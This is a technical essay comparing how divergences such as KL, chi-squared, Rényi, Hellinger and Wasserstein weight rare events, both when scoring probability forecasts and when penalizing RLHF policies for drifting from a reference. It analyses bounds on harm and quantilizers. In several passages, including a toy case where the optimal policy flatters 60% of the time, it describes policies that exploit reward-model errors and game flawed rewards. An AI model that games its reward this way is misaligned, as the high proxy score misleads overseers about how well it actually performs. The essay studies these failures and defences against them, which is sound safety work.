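# Tail Sensitivity of the Divergences Used to Score Forecasts and Regularize AI Policies

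## What it means to score a forecast or hold a policy near a reference

A divergence is a number that measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive when they differ. There are many divergences because "far apart" can mean several things. Suppose one distribution gives a flood a chance of one in a thousand and another gives it one in a million. The difference between the two probabilities is tiny, but their ratio is a thousand. Some divergences respond mainly to the difference and others mainly to the ratio, so they can give similar results for ordinary outcomes but different results for rare ones.

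Machine learning uses divergences to score probability forecasts against outcomes and to keep an AI system close to an earlier, trusted version while training it to earn a high reward. In both tasks, the divergence is often part of a familiar formula, and people who choose the formula may not notice that they are also choosing how much rare events count.

### A forecast and its score

Suppose a forecaster announces a 10% chance of rain for tomorrow, and it rains. A scoring rule turns the announced probability and the outcome into a penalty, and Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, define three common ones. The Brier score is the squared gap between the announced probability and the outcome, with rain counted as 1 and no rain as 0. The forecaster's penalty is therefore 0.81 if it rains and 0.01 if it stays dry. The log score is minus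 the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened: 2.30 for rain, 0.11 for a dry day. The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, handles quantities such as tomorrow's temperature. It uses the forecast's cumulative distribution function F, where F(x) is the forecast probability that the outcome is at most x:

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx

Here y is the observed value, and 1{y ≤ x} equals 1 when y is at most x and 0 otherwise. For each threshold x, the integrand is the Brier score for the event "the outcome is at most x", and the integral adds these scores over all thresholds.

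A single day's score means little, so evaluators average scores over many days. Suppose the true chance of rain is 20%. A forecaster who announces 10% has an expected log score of 0.545 and an expected Brier score of 0.170, while one who announces 20% has expected scores of 0.500 and 0.160. Both scores are penalties, so the true probability does better under both rules, and no other forecast would do better still. A scoring rule is proper if no forecast has a better expected score than the true distribution, and strictly proper if every other forecast has a worse one.

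Under a proper score, a forecaster who reports the truth has the best expected score, but propriety doesn't determine how the others rank. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that different proper scores can rank two imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data, and in practice all forecasters are imperfect.

### A policy and its reference

In reinforcement learning a policy is a rule that gives each possible action a probability. For a language model the actions are answers to a prompt. Na, Na and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic-Aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment*, describe the standard recipe, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first fine-tune a model on example answers, which yields the reference policy. They then fit a reward model to human preferences between answers. Finally they train a new policy to maximize

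E_π[r] − β D(π, π_ref)

where π is the new policy, π_ref the reference, r the reward model's score for an answer, E_π the average over answers drawn from π, D a divergence and β a positive weight.

Developers add the penalty because the reward is only a proxy for the true utility of the answers, which the reward model estimates from limited data. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual failure: the policy moves into regions where the reward model had few examples and exploits its errors there, so the proxy reward rises while real performance falls.

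In a toy case used below, the reference policy gives a plain answer 99% of the time and a flattering one 1% of the time. The reward model scores the plain answer 0 and the flattering answer 5. The best policy always flatters if there is no penalty. How often it flatters under a penalty depends on β and the choice of D.

### The divergences

Let P be the first distribution and Q the second, and let p and q be the probabilities they give to an outcome. The density ratio is w = p/q. For continuous outcomes, densities replace probabilities and integrals replace sums. *On choosing and bounding probability metrics* (Gibbs and Su, 2002) collects most of the following formulas. The formulas for the Rényi family come from *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (van Erven and Harremoës, 2012).

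| Divergence of P from Q | Formula | In terms of the density ratio w |
|---|---|---|
| Kullback–Leibler (KL) | Σ p ln(p/q) | average of ln w under P |
| Chi-squared | Σ (p − q)²/q | variance of w under Q |
| Rényi, order α | ln(Σ p^α q^(1−α)) / (α − 1) | log of the average of w^α under Q, divided by α − 1 |
| Hellinger, squared | 1 − Σ √(pq) | 1 minus the average of √w under Q |
| Total variation | Σ max(p − q, 0) | average excess of w over 1, under Q |
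| Wasserstein | least average cost c(x, y) over all ways of pairing P with Q | does not use w |

KL takes the logarithm of the ratio, so a ratio of a million enters the average as about 14. The chi-squared divergence also equals the average of w under P, minus one, so a ratio of a million enters that average as a million. The order α sets how heavily the Rényi divergence weights large ratios. At order 1 the divergence is KL, at order 2 it is ln(1 + chi-squared), and at infinite order it is the logarithm of the largest ratio, however improbable the outcome that has it. Van Erven and Harremoës prove that the Rényi divergence never decreases as α grows.

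Hellinger and total variation, by contrast, cannot exceed 1, and a single outcome adds at most half the larger of the two probabilities that P and Q give it. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same event. Authors scale these two distances differently, so a value is hard to interpret without its formula. For example, van Erven and Harremoës use a squared Hellinger distance and a total variation twice as large as those in the table.

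The Wasserstein distance depends on how far apart the outcomes are. On the real line, with distance as the cost, it equals the area between the two cumulative distribution functions. Na and colleagues illustrate this dependence with a model naming what is in a picture of a small cat. The reference policy favors "cat", one trained policy favors "kitten" and another favors "table". A Wasserstein distance can reflect that "kitten" is the smaller departure if someone supplies a sensible cost between words, which a word-by-word ratio of probabilities cannot do. For safety, the cost also has to reflect which substitutions are harmful.

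KL, chi-squared, squared Hellinger and total variation are f-divergences, which have the form Σ q f(p/q) for some convex function f with f(1) = 0. A Rényi divergence is an increasing function of an f-divergence. Wasserstein distance is not an f-divergence.

### Forward and reverse

KL is not symmetric, and the names of its two directions are easy to confuse. *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions* (2026) gives the usual convention, in which one distribution stays fixed while an optimizer adjusts the other, and forward KL puts the fixed one first. In scoring, the truth is fixed, so forward KL is KL(truth || forecast) and reverse KL is KL(forecast || truth). In training, the reference is fixed, so forward KL is KL(reference || policy) and reverse KL is KL(policy || reference).

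The two tasks default to opposite directions of KL divergence. The log score leads to forward KL, as shown below, while the standard RLHF penalty is reverse KL. "The KL divergence" can therefore mean either quantity, and a reader who moves between the two literatures can easily confuse them.

Forward KL is large when the second distribution gives far too little probability to an outcome that the first includes. If a flood has a 1% chance and the forecast gives it none, forward KL is infinite, while reverse KL is about 0.01. The same asymmetry applies in training. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) describes forward KL as penalizing a policy for giving too little probability to answers that the reference supports, and reverse KL as discouraging answers that the reference would hardly ever give. Reverse KL is therefore the natural choice for preventing strange new behavior, but it does little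 to prevent the loss of rare but valuable behavior, such as a refusal that the reference policy gives to one prompt in ten thousand.

### The best policy under the usual penalty

With reverse KL as the penalty, the training objective has an exact solution:

π_opt(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)

Each answer y keeps its reference probability times an exponential factor in its reward, and Z rescales the total to 1. This is the exponentially tilted optimum. To see why it is best, solve the formula for the reward, r = β ln(π_opt/π_ref) + β ln Z, and put that into the objective. The reference policy cancels, and what remains is

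E_π[r] − β KL(π || π_ref) = β ln Z − β KL(π || π_opt)

The first term on the right does not depend on π, and the second is zero only when π is the tilted policy. Any other policy therefore scores below the maximum by exactly β times its reverse KL from the tilted policy. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) also derives this identity.

In the toy case with β = 1, the flattering answer has weight 0.01 × e⁵, about 1.48, and the plain answer has weight 0.99, so the best policy flatters 60% of the time. At β = 2 the share drops to 11%. At β = 1, a policy that always flatters gets the full reward of 5 but incurs a penalty of ln 100, or about 4.6, and scores 0.51 below the optimum. Even if flattery has no true utility, the policy that flatters 60% of the time optimizes this objective correctly.

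Physicists know the tilted distribution as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces its use in control theory to work by Kappen in 2005 and Todorov in 2007, which the fine-tuning literature "largely rediscovered". *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the reference policy as the prior, the exponentiated reward as the evidence, and the tilted policy as the posterior. All of this requires Z to be finite, but when the reward is heavy-tailed, Z is infinite for every β.

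For other f-divergences, Wu and colleagues give a general solution. The density ratio of the best policy to the reference is g((r − λ)/β), where g is the inverse of the derivative of f and λ is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. They require the slope of f to be unbounded near zero, so that the best policy never drops an answer entirely. Chi-squared doesn't meet this requirement. Its ratio is 1 + (r − λ)/(2β) wherever that is positive, and zero elsewhere. Where it is positive, the ratio grows linearly with the reward, whereas under reverse KL it grows exponentially. In the toy case at β = 1, the flattering answer rises only from 1% to about 3.5%, although the same β may not be equally strict under both divergences.

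### How a score becomes a divergence

A forecast's expected regret is its expected score minus the expected score of the truth. It is zero for the true distribution and, under a strictly proper rule, positive for everything else, so it is a divergence. If the truth gives an outcome probability t and the forecaster announces a, the expected regret under the log score is

Σ t (−ln a) − Σ t (−ln t) = Σ t ln(t/a) = KL(truth || forecast)

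In the rain example, with t = 20% and a = 10%, this comes to 0.044, the gap between the two expected scores before rounding. The Brier regret there is 0.01, the square of the ten-point error. With several outcomes, it is the sum of the squared errors. For CRPS, the regret is the integrated squared difference between the two cumulative distribution functions. The Brier and CRPS regrets are symmetric in truth and forecast, but the log score's is not. In *Using proper divergence functions to evaluate climate models*, Thorarinsdottir, Gneiting and Gissibl (2013) print the log score's divergence with its arguments in the reverse of the order their own definition gives, which suggests that even specialists can easily confuse the two directions.

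These regrets share a geometry. Take a convex function G on probability distributions and draw its tangent at the forecast. The height of G above that tangent, measured at the truth, is a Bregman divergence:

G(truth) − G(forecast) − ∇G(forecast) · (truth − forecast)

A theorem of Gneiting and Raftery, which Waghmare and Ziegel restate, shows that under mild conditions every proper score comes from a convex function G, which is minus the expected score when the forecast is the true distribution. Choosing G = Σ t ln t gives the KL divergence, and G = Σ t² gives the squared distance. *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025) proves the correspondence in both directions for events with two outcomes.

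Scoring regrets are therefore Bregman divergences, while most of the divergences in the table are f-divergences. Jiao, Courtade and colleagues (2014), in *Information Measures*, prove that KL, up to a constant factor, is the only divergence in both families. Earlier proofs required at least three possible outcomes, but theirs also covers two. With three or more outcomes, any divergence that is a sum over outcomes and never increases when one merges or scrambles them must be an f-divergence. This is not true with only two outcomes, because the squared distance meets both conditions but is not an f-divergence.

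Few divergences can serve as scores because an average score over observed outcomes estimates a sum of the form Σ t · S(forecast, outcome), where the true probabilities t appear only to the first power. The regret adds a term that depends only on the true distribution, so it does not affect how forecasts rank. Reverse KL does not have this form because it multiplies the forecast's probabilities by the logarithm of the true ones. Hellinger combines the forecast with √t, and chi-squared combines it with t² or 1/t, depending on the direction. Total variation and Wasserstein involve absolute differences. No penalty computed outcome by outcome will average to any of these divergences, so an evaluator who wants to use them needs the true distribution or a substitute for it.

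The observed sample is the obvious stand-in for the true distribution, but measuring a forecast's distance from it can reward the wrong forecast. Bellemare, Danihelka and colleagues (2017), in *The Cramer Distance as a Solution to Biased Wasserstein Gradients*, show this with a coin. If the coin lands heads 10% of the time, the expected Wasserstein distance from the forecast to a single toss is 0.18 for a forecast of 10% and only 0.10 for a forecast of "never heads". More tosses help with this coin, but for any sample size there is some coin for which a certain forecast has a lower expected distance than the true probability. If heads has a 1% chance and the sample is 50 tosses, the best forecast by this measure is again "never heads", because most such samples contain no heads. Thorarinsdottir and colleagues report a similar fault with continuous outcomes and also find that the Hellinger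 distance generally fails on finite samples. The regrets of proper scores do not have this defect at any sample size.

A developer training a policy does not have to estimate the reference distribution from outcomes, because both the policy and the reference are models that output probabilities. The developer can draw an answer from the policy, compute its probability under each model and take the log of the ratio. Averaging this over many answers estimates reverse KL, which a forecaster's judge cannot compute from outcomes alone.

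### Calibration

A forecaster is calibrated if, among the days with an announced 10% chance of rain, it rains on 10%. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) gives the general definition, in which the outcome, given the forecast, follows the distribution that the forecast describes. The expected calibration error is a common summary of how far forecasts depart from calibration. To compute it, one sorts forecasts into bins by announced probability, takes the absolute gap between the average forecast and the observed frequency in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the forecasts.

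Calibration is a weaker requirement than a good score. If it rains on 20% of days, a forecaster who announces 20% every day is calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. The forecast lacks what Lerch and colleagues call sharpness, meaning how concentrated it is. Proper scores assess both calibration and sharpness. Expected calibration error is also nearly insensitive to rare events. A forecaster who assigns zero probability to an event whose true chance is one in a thousand adds at most 0.001 to it.

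### Three tails

The tail of a distribution is its rare or extreme part, but the word has three different meanings in these literatures. The tail of outcomes is extreme events, such as floods or market crashes. The tail of rewards describes how often answers drawn from the reference policy get an extreme score from the reward model. The tail of density ratios is the set of cases to which one distribution gives far more probability than another.

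An outcome's rarity does not determine its density ratio, which here is its true probability divided by its forecast probability. If a flood's true and forecast probabilities are both one in a million, the flood is deep in the tail of outcomes, but its density ratio is exactly 1. If ordinary drizzle has a forecast probability of one in ten thousand and a true probability of 30%, its ratio is 3,000, even though drizzle is not extreme weather.

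A distribution is heavy-tailed if its tail shrinks more slowly than every exponential, and light-tailed otherwise. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, grade tails by a parameter θ, where the chance of exceeding t is at most about exp(−t^θ) after rescaling. θ = 2 corresponds to tails like a normal distribution's, θ = 1 corresponds to exponential tails, and values below 1 allow heavy tails. Power-law tails, where the chance of exceeding t falls like a negative power of t, are heavier than any in this family. A reward confined to a fixed range, as in the theory of Wu and colleagues, cannot be heavy-tailed, however inaccurate it is for rare answers.

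Under the usual penalty, the tail of the density ratios at the tilted optimum depends on the tail of the rewards, but a light-tailed reward can produce heavy-tailed density ratios. Suppose that under the reference policy the chance of a reward above t is e^(−t), which is light-tailed, and that β is greater than 1, so that Z is finite. The density ratio of the best policy to the reference is e^(r/β)/Z, and the chance that it exceeds a large number x falls like x^(−β), which is a power law and therefore heavy-tailed.

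## Theory: how much each divergence lets a rare event grow

### Two forecasts of a 1% event

Suppose a flood has a true chance of 1% each season. Forecaster A announces 0.1% and forecaster B announces 3%. A is off by 0.9 percentage points and B by 2, so A is closer in absolute terms. But A is too low by a factor of ten and B is too high by a factor of three, so B is closer in ratio. The divergences split in the same way:

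| Divergence | A (0.1%) | B (3%) | Better forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL (log score regret) | 0.0141 | 0.0092 | B |
| Chi-squared, truth from forecast | 0.081 | 0.014 | B |
| Rényi of infinite order, truth from forecast | 2.30 | 0.020 | B |
| Reverse KL | 0.0067 | 0.0132 | A |
| Chi-squared, forecast from truth | 0.0082 | 0.0404 | A |
| Squared Hellinger | 0.00235 | 0.00273 | A |
| Brier regret | 0.000081 | 0.000400 | A |
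| Total variation, and Wasserstein with cost 1 between flood and no flood | 0.009 | 0.020 | A |

The forward KL result can be reproduced by adding up log-score penalties over 10,000 seasons, about 100 of which have floods. In each flood season, A's penalty exceeds B's by ln 30, or 3.40, for a total of 340. In each of the other 9,900 seasons, B's penalty exceeds A's by 0.0295, for a total of 292. B's total penalty is therefore 48 lower than A's, and dividing by 10,000 gives the gap in the table.

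With two outcomes, the chi-squared divergence of truth from forecast is the squared error divided by a(1 − a), where a is the announced probability. A's squared error is one fifth of B's, but A's denominator is 1/29 of B's, so A's divergence is larger. If we instead measure the divergence of forecast from truth, the denominator is 0.01 × 0.99 for both forecasters, and A's divergence is smaller because its error is smaller.

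Reverse KL also uses the logarithm of the ratio but weights the logarithm by the forecast's probability, so A's tenfold error has a weight of only 0.001. Even a forecaster who gave the flood zero probability, and so had an infinite forward KL, would beat B under both reverse KL and the Brier score.

The Hellinger distance compares the square roots of probabilities. The square root of the true probability is 0.100, and the forecasts' square roots are 0.032 and 0.173, so their errors are nearly equal, at 0.068 and 0.073.

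The ranking also depends on the true chance. With these two forecasts, the log score ranks A higher when the true chance is below 0.86%, and the Brier score ranks A higher when it is below 1.55%. The two rules give different rankings only between those values.

Which ranking is right depends on who uses the forecast. Suppose a flood does damage of 1, and protection that prevents all of it costs r. A sensible user buys protection when the chance of a flood exceeds r. A's forecast leads users whose r is between 0.1% and 1% to go unprotected when they should buy protection, and B's leads users whose r is between 1% and 3% to buy it when they shouldn't. A misled user loses |0.01 − r| on average. Adding up this loss over all values of r with equal weight gives half the Brier regret, while weighting each r by 1/(r(1 − r)) gives forward KL exactly. That second weight is about 500 at r = 0.2% and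 about 50 at r = 2%, so the log score mostly reflects users for whom protection is cheap compared with the damage, who are usually the users who matter in a catastrophe.

### From a divergence to a ceiling on harm

For training, we want to know how much harm a policy can do while its divergence from the reference stays small. Suppose the reference gives a harmful answer with probability one in a million, and the policy is within 0.1 of the reference under some divergence.

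Only two outcomes matter here, harmful and harmless, even if there are billions of possible answers. Van Erven and Harremoës prove that applying the same operation to two distributions never increases the Rényi divergence between them, a property called the data-processing inequality. The f-divergences have this property too. Sorting answers into harmful and harmless is such an operation, so the divergence between the two-outcome distributions is also at most 0.1. The resulting ceiling is exact, because a policy can reach it by keeping the reference's proportions within each group and changing only the total probability of harm.

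Let q be the reference's probability of harm and p the policy's. Under reverse KL, the largest allowed p solves

p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) = 0.1

With q at one in a million, p is 0.0119, or about 1.2%. Harm has become 12,000 times as likely, but the first term multiplies the logarithm of that ratio, 9.4, by p, which gives only 0.112. The second term is −0.012.

Suppose the reference gives a harmful answer with probability q, one in a million, the policy does so with probability p, and the divergence between them is limited to 0.1. Forward KL averages over the reference's answers, which are almost never harmful, so the limit becomes −ln(1 − p) = 0.1 and p can reach 9.5%. For squared Hellinger, the limit is roughly √(1 − p) = 0.9, so p can reach 19%. Total variation lets p exceed q by 0.1. For the chi-squared divergence of policy from reference, (p − q)² = 0.1 × q(1 − q), so p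 can reach about 0.03%. Infinite-order Rényi limits the ratio of policy to reference probability to e^0.1, or 1.105, for every answer, so p can be at most 1.105q.

| Divergence | Allowed harm at 0.1, reference one in a million | At 0.1, reference one in a billion | At a matched budget, reference one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared Hellinger | 19% | 19% | 1.0% |
| Total variation | 10% | 10% | 10% |
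| Forward KL | 9.5% | 9.5% | 2.0% |
| Reverse KL | 1.2% | 0.68% | 0.29% |
| Chi-squared | 0.032% | 0.0010% | 0.020% |
| Infinite-order Rényi | 1.1 in a million | 1.1 in a billion | 1.2 in a million |

The last column is included because a limit of 0.1 is stricter under some divergences than others. For instance, chi-squared is never smaller than KL, so a limit of 0.1 is tighter on chi-squared. For a fairer comparison, we can set each limit so that it just permits the same harmless change, such as raising a common answer from 50% to 60%. Squared Hellinger and forward KL then allow much less harm than before, but the last three rows keep their order and the gaps between them remain large.

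The middle column shows how much the ceiling falls when the reference is a thousand times safer. Under total variation, Hellinger and forward KL, it barely changes. Under reverse KL it falls by less than half, because the reference's harm probability enters only through a logarithm. Chi-squared lowers it by a factor of about 32, roughly the square root of 1,000, and only infinite-order Rényi lowers it by the full factor of 1,000. If a safety case infers that a policy is very safe because it is "close" to a very safe reference, the strength of that inference depends on which divergence measures closeness.

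### Long answers

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The probability of the answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it. The density ratio of a whole sequence is therefore a product of one-step ratios, and its logarithm is a sum. Averaging that sum over answers drawn from the policy shows that the reverse KL of an answer is the sum of the average reverse KLs of its tokens. *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (Chen, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) reviews methods that rely on sequence density ratios in fields from chemistry to climate science.

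A seemingly negligible average of 0.01 nats per token (a nat is the unit of KL with natural logarithms) adds up to 10 nats over 1,000 tokens. If we replace 0.1 with 10 in the equation above and keep the reference probability at one in a million, the allowed probability of harm is about 76%.

The stricter divergences also give weaker bounds for longer answers. Chen and colleagues point out that 1 plus chi-squared multiplies over independent steps. If chi-squared is at most 0.01 at every token, whatever came before, it can reach 1.01^1000 − 1, or about 21,000, over 1,000 tokens. A harm with a starting probability of one in a million then has a ceiling of 14%. If every token's log ratio is at most 0.01, the whole answer's log ratio is at most 10, its density ratio is at most 22,000, and the ceiling is 2.2%. A KL figure is therefore nearly meaningless as a safety bound unless it is labeled as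 per token or per answer.

These ceilings are worst cases. A policy that opened every answer with a phrase the reference uses once in 22,000 answers would also have a KL of 10 nats, yet it could be no more harmful than the reference. The size of the KL alone doesn't distinguish a harmful change from a harmless one.

### Capping the density ratio

Infinite-order Rényi divergence gives the strongest bound because it limits the probability ratio for every answer, however rare. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023) base a copyright guarantee on this limit in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*. Their reference is a model trained without access to a particular work. If the log ratio of the deployed model's probability to the reference's is at most k bits for every output on a given prompt, the deployed model is at most 2^k times as likely as the reference to produce a copy of that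 work. This follows from summing the inequality over all outputs that count as copies.

A similar bound holds for KL if the log ratio stays close to its average. If it strays from that average by more than a fraction ε with probability at most δ, the chance of a copy is at most 2^((1+ε)k) times the reference's chance, plus δ. For the policy with 1.2% harm, the log ratio averages 0.1 nats but is 9.4 on harmful answers and about −0.01 on the others. For any ordinary ε, δ is then at least 1.2%, so the bound is at least 1.2% however safe the reference was.

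A cap on the ratio keeps an output rare only if the reference rarely produces it on the same prompt. Vyas and colleagues give the example of a prompt that contains the copyrighted text and asks the model to print it. Even a model that never saw the work will comply, which they consider acceptable for copyright. The cap is less reassuring for safety, because if an adversarial prompt gets harmful answers from the reference 30% of the time, a cap of 0.1 nats allows the policy to give them 33% of the time.

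*Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) proves that a model can satisfy the copyright criterion and still enable verbatim copying. It also notes that the criterion guarantees nothing about many prompts taken together. Log ratios add up over separate outputs as they do over tokens, so if a user assembles a work from 100 outputs, the cap on the log ratio is 100 times as large.

Checking a cap is also hard, because the answer that breaks it may never appear in a sample. Designing a policy that obeys the cap by construction is easier.

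### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes. It starts from a base distribution over actions, such as those a human would be likely to take. It ranks the actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction s, in proportion to their base probabilities. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, gives the formal definition and proves that no action becomes more than 1/s times as likely as it was under the base distribution.

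Suppose each action causes a hidden amount of harm that is never negative. Since no action's probability grows by more than a factor of 1/s, neither does the expected harm. A quantilizer that samples from the top 10% causes at most 10 times as much expected harm as the base distribution, and one that samples from the top 1% causes at most 100 times as much. If an action drawn from the base distribution has a one-in-a-million chance of being harmful, an action drawn from the top-10% quantilizer has at most a 10-in-a-million chance.

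When the cutoff falls between two actions, a quantilizer is the base distribution conditioned on a set of actions with total probability s. Van Erven and Harremoës show that such a distribution has a Rényi divergence of ln(1/s) from the base at every order. The top-10% quantilizer therefore has a reverse KL of 2.3 nats. Another policy with the same reverse KL could do harm 20% of the time.

The cap lowers the average reward. Suppose rewards under the base distribution follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The top-10% quantilizer then has an average reward of 1.75. The exponentially tilted policy, which is the best one under a KL penalty, reaches 2.15 at the same KL divergence of 2.3 nats. But it has no cap on how much more likely an answer can become, and an answer with a reward of 5 becomes about 4,600 times as likely as under the base distribution. Whether the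 higher average reward justifies this depends on whether answers with a reward of 5 are excellent or are errors in the reward model.

Best-of-N has a cap too, because an answer can't become more than N times as likely as under the reference. Zhang and colleagues show that the Rényi divergence of best-of-N from the reference is at most ln N. In the normal example, best-of-10 has an average reward of 1.54, less than the quantilizer with the same cap. Taylor proved that quantilizing gives the highest average reward for any given cap on the ratio, because it makes the best actions as likely as the cap allows and drops all the others. Taylor also proved that no other strategy has a better worst case, since an adversary can put all the hidden harm on whichever action has the largest ratio.

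The choice of s can greatly change the guaranteed net value. In the normal example, suppose the base distribution has an average hidden cost of 0.1. The guaranteed net value is then the quantilizer's average reward minus 0.1/s, which is −0.1 for imitating the base distribution (s = 1), 0.90 for the top 20%, 0.75 for the top 10% and −7.3 for the top 1%.

This guarantee assumes that hidden effects can be very bad but not very good. Carey shows that if hidden losses have a limit and hidden gains don't, either plain optimization or plain imitation has a better guarantee. If neither has a limit, only imitation has any guarantee. The essay *when to use quantilization* explains these theorems and adds that people must put everything important into either the reward or the demonstrations. It leaves open whether any realistic task qualifies.

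Carey also tested quantilizers in three simulated games with deliberately flawed rewards. In each game, a standard reinforcement learner earned a high flawed reward but a low true score, and the quantilizers had better true scores. One quantilizer also clearly beat imitation in a hopping task, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in a driving task and in pinball, the only game where the theoretical guarantee applied. The abstract's claim that quantilization "outperforms baselines" overstates these results. The test was also indirect, because the quantilizers were networks trained to copy the best demonstrations and only approximated the distribution in the theorems.

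MIRI lists repeated decisions as another weakness. If the cost depends on a whole sequence of actions, the caps on the probability ratio multiply, so six decisions by a top-10% quantilizer allow a ratio of a million. *Quantilal Control for Finite MDPs* extends quantilization to multi-step decisions by assuming that the unknown cost is a penalty added to the reward. It also gives a polynomial-time algorithm for finding the policy.

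Ordinary penalties also cap the ratio if the reward has an upper limit and training finds the optimum. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) shows that, for rewards between 0 and R, the ratio can reach about e^(R/β) under reverse KL but only about 1 + R/β, up to a constant factor, when the penalty also includes chi-squared. When R/β = 10, these are about 22,000 and 11. If the policy is the exact KL optimum, raising the probability of harm from one in a million to 1.2% therefore requires R/β of at least 9.4. There is no such cap if the reward has no upper limit.

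Zhang and colleagues derive the best policy when the Rényi divergence of order α is capped instead. Unless the cap is loose enough for the policy to give only top-scoring answers, the density ratio is proportional to (r − t)^(1/(α − 1)) for rewards r above a threshold t, and zero below it. At order 2, the ratio rises linearly above the threshold, as it does with a chi-squared penalty. As α grows, the exponent approaches zero and the policy approaches a quantilizer, which has the same ratio for every answer above the threshold. The order α therefore controls how much more an extreme reward can raise an answer's probability than a merely good one can.

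### Distance between outcomes

None of these ceilings depends on how different a harmful outcome is from a harmless one. A Wasserstein bound depends on little else. Let d be the smallest cost between any harmful outcome and any harmless one. Raising the probability of harm from q to p means moving at least p − q of probability across that gap, at a cost of at least d per unit, so

p ≤ q + W/d

where W is the Wasserstein distance. If W is 0.1, harm can rise by at most 10 percentage points when d is 1 and by 0.1 points when d is 100. When d is 0.1 or less, the bound rules out nothing.

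For language the gap can be tiny. "Take 5 mg" and "take 50 mg" differ by one character, so a distance based on similarity of wording treats them as close. With continuous outcomes there may be no gap. Water levels just below and just above the top of a levee are almost the same height, so a Wasserstein distance based on height can't bound the chance of a flood. It does bound the error in the average water level, which KL can't do.

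Huggins, Kasprzak and colleagues (2019) prove in *Validated Variational Inference via Practical Posterior Error Bounds* that a small reverse KL does not limit the error in an approximation's mean or variance. Variational inference replaces a Bayesian posterior that is too hard to compute with a simpler distribution, usually the one with the smallest reverse KL. They construct pairs of single-peaked distributions with reverse KL below 0.9 whose means differ by arbitrarily many of the exact posterior's standard deviations. In another construction, the reverse KL is below 0.12 and the exact variance exceeds the approximate one by an arbitrarily large factor. Both KL values are small compared with those in practice, which they report can easily range from 1 to nearly 500.

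The variance example uses a standard normal distribution as the approximation and a t-distribution, whose tails follow a power law, as the exact posterior. The t-distribution's variance grows without limit as its degrees of freedom fall toward 2. The extra variance comes from rare values far from the center, which the normal approximation almost never produces. Reverse KL averages over draws from the approximation, so those values hardly affect it. Moving to a higher order doesn't solve the problem. The paper also gives pairs in which the Rényi divergence of order 2 of the exact posterior from the approximation is below 0.4, but the approximation's mean and variance are both arbitrarily wrong.

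KL and the other Rényi divergences are computed from density ratios, which have no units. If every outcome becomes a thousand times larger under both distributions, these divergences stay the same, while the difference in means and the Wasserstein distance grow a thousandfold. For an AI policy, KL is therefore the same whether a rare failure costs a thousand dollars or a billion.

Huggins and colleagues prove that if the Wasserstein distance is at most ε, the means differ by at most ε. If the version that uses squared distances is at most ε, the standard deviations also differ by at most ε. More generally, if a quantity changes by at most L per unit of distance, its average changes by at most Lε. The ceiling on harm is the case where L is 1/d, the slope of an indicator of harm that rises from 0 to 1 across a gap of d.

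Computing ε is difficult, but it can be bounded by combining a Rényi divergence with a measure of the approximation's spread, which supplies the missing units. On a standard test problem, estimating the effect of coaching in eight schools, the bound was 983 for a poor setup of the model, correctly signaling a problem, and 15 for a better one. Even with the better setup, the bound was about 100 times the larger of the actual errors, which were 0.14 for the means and 0.03 for the standard deviations on a problem whose overall scale is about 10.

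## Theory: why no proper score can vouch for a forecast's tail

### The dispute over the log score

The log score imposes an infinite penalty on a forecaster who gives zero probability to something that then happens, however good their other forecasts are. In *Axiomatic Characterization of the Quadratic Scoring Rule*, Selten (1998) called the log score hypersensitive to small probabilities and preferred the quadratic score, of which the Brier score is a version. Suppose a theory gives zero probability to an outcome that occurs once in a million trials. The theory may be excellent for every practical purpose, and its Brier regret is only 10⁻¹², but its expected log score is infinite.

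Selten derived the quadratic score from four properties he thought a score should have. One of them, neutrality, requires that the loss from believing one theory when another is true stays the same if the two theories are swapped. The log score is not neutral because KL is not symmetric.

The two scores also differ on small errors. For a forecast close to the true probability p, the expected regret is about half the squared error times a factor that *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) calls the penalty. The factor is 2 for the Brier score at every p. For the log score it is 1/(p(1 − p)), which is 4 at even odds, about 100 at 1% and about 10,000 at 0.01%. The direction of the error also matters for the log score. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) proves that when two forecasts have equal and opposite errors, the one nearer to even odds has the better expected log score.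 If the true chance is 1%, a forecast of 1.5% has a log regret of 0.0010 and a forecast of 0.5% has one of 0.0019, although their Brier regrets are equal.

Defenders of the log score consider this severity a merit. A forecaster who says "never" makes a claim that a single occurrence refutes, and could have avoided the infinite penalty by announcing a small positive probability. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) recommends the log score to anyone who needs to distinguish very low probabilities from extremely low ones, because the score gives forecasters a reason to think hard before announcing either. Suppose a reactor has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing each year and its operator announces 1 in 10 million. The Brier regret is 10⁻⁸, which is too small for any realistic evaluation to detect. The log regret is 0.0006, which is also small but about 60,000 times as large.

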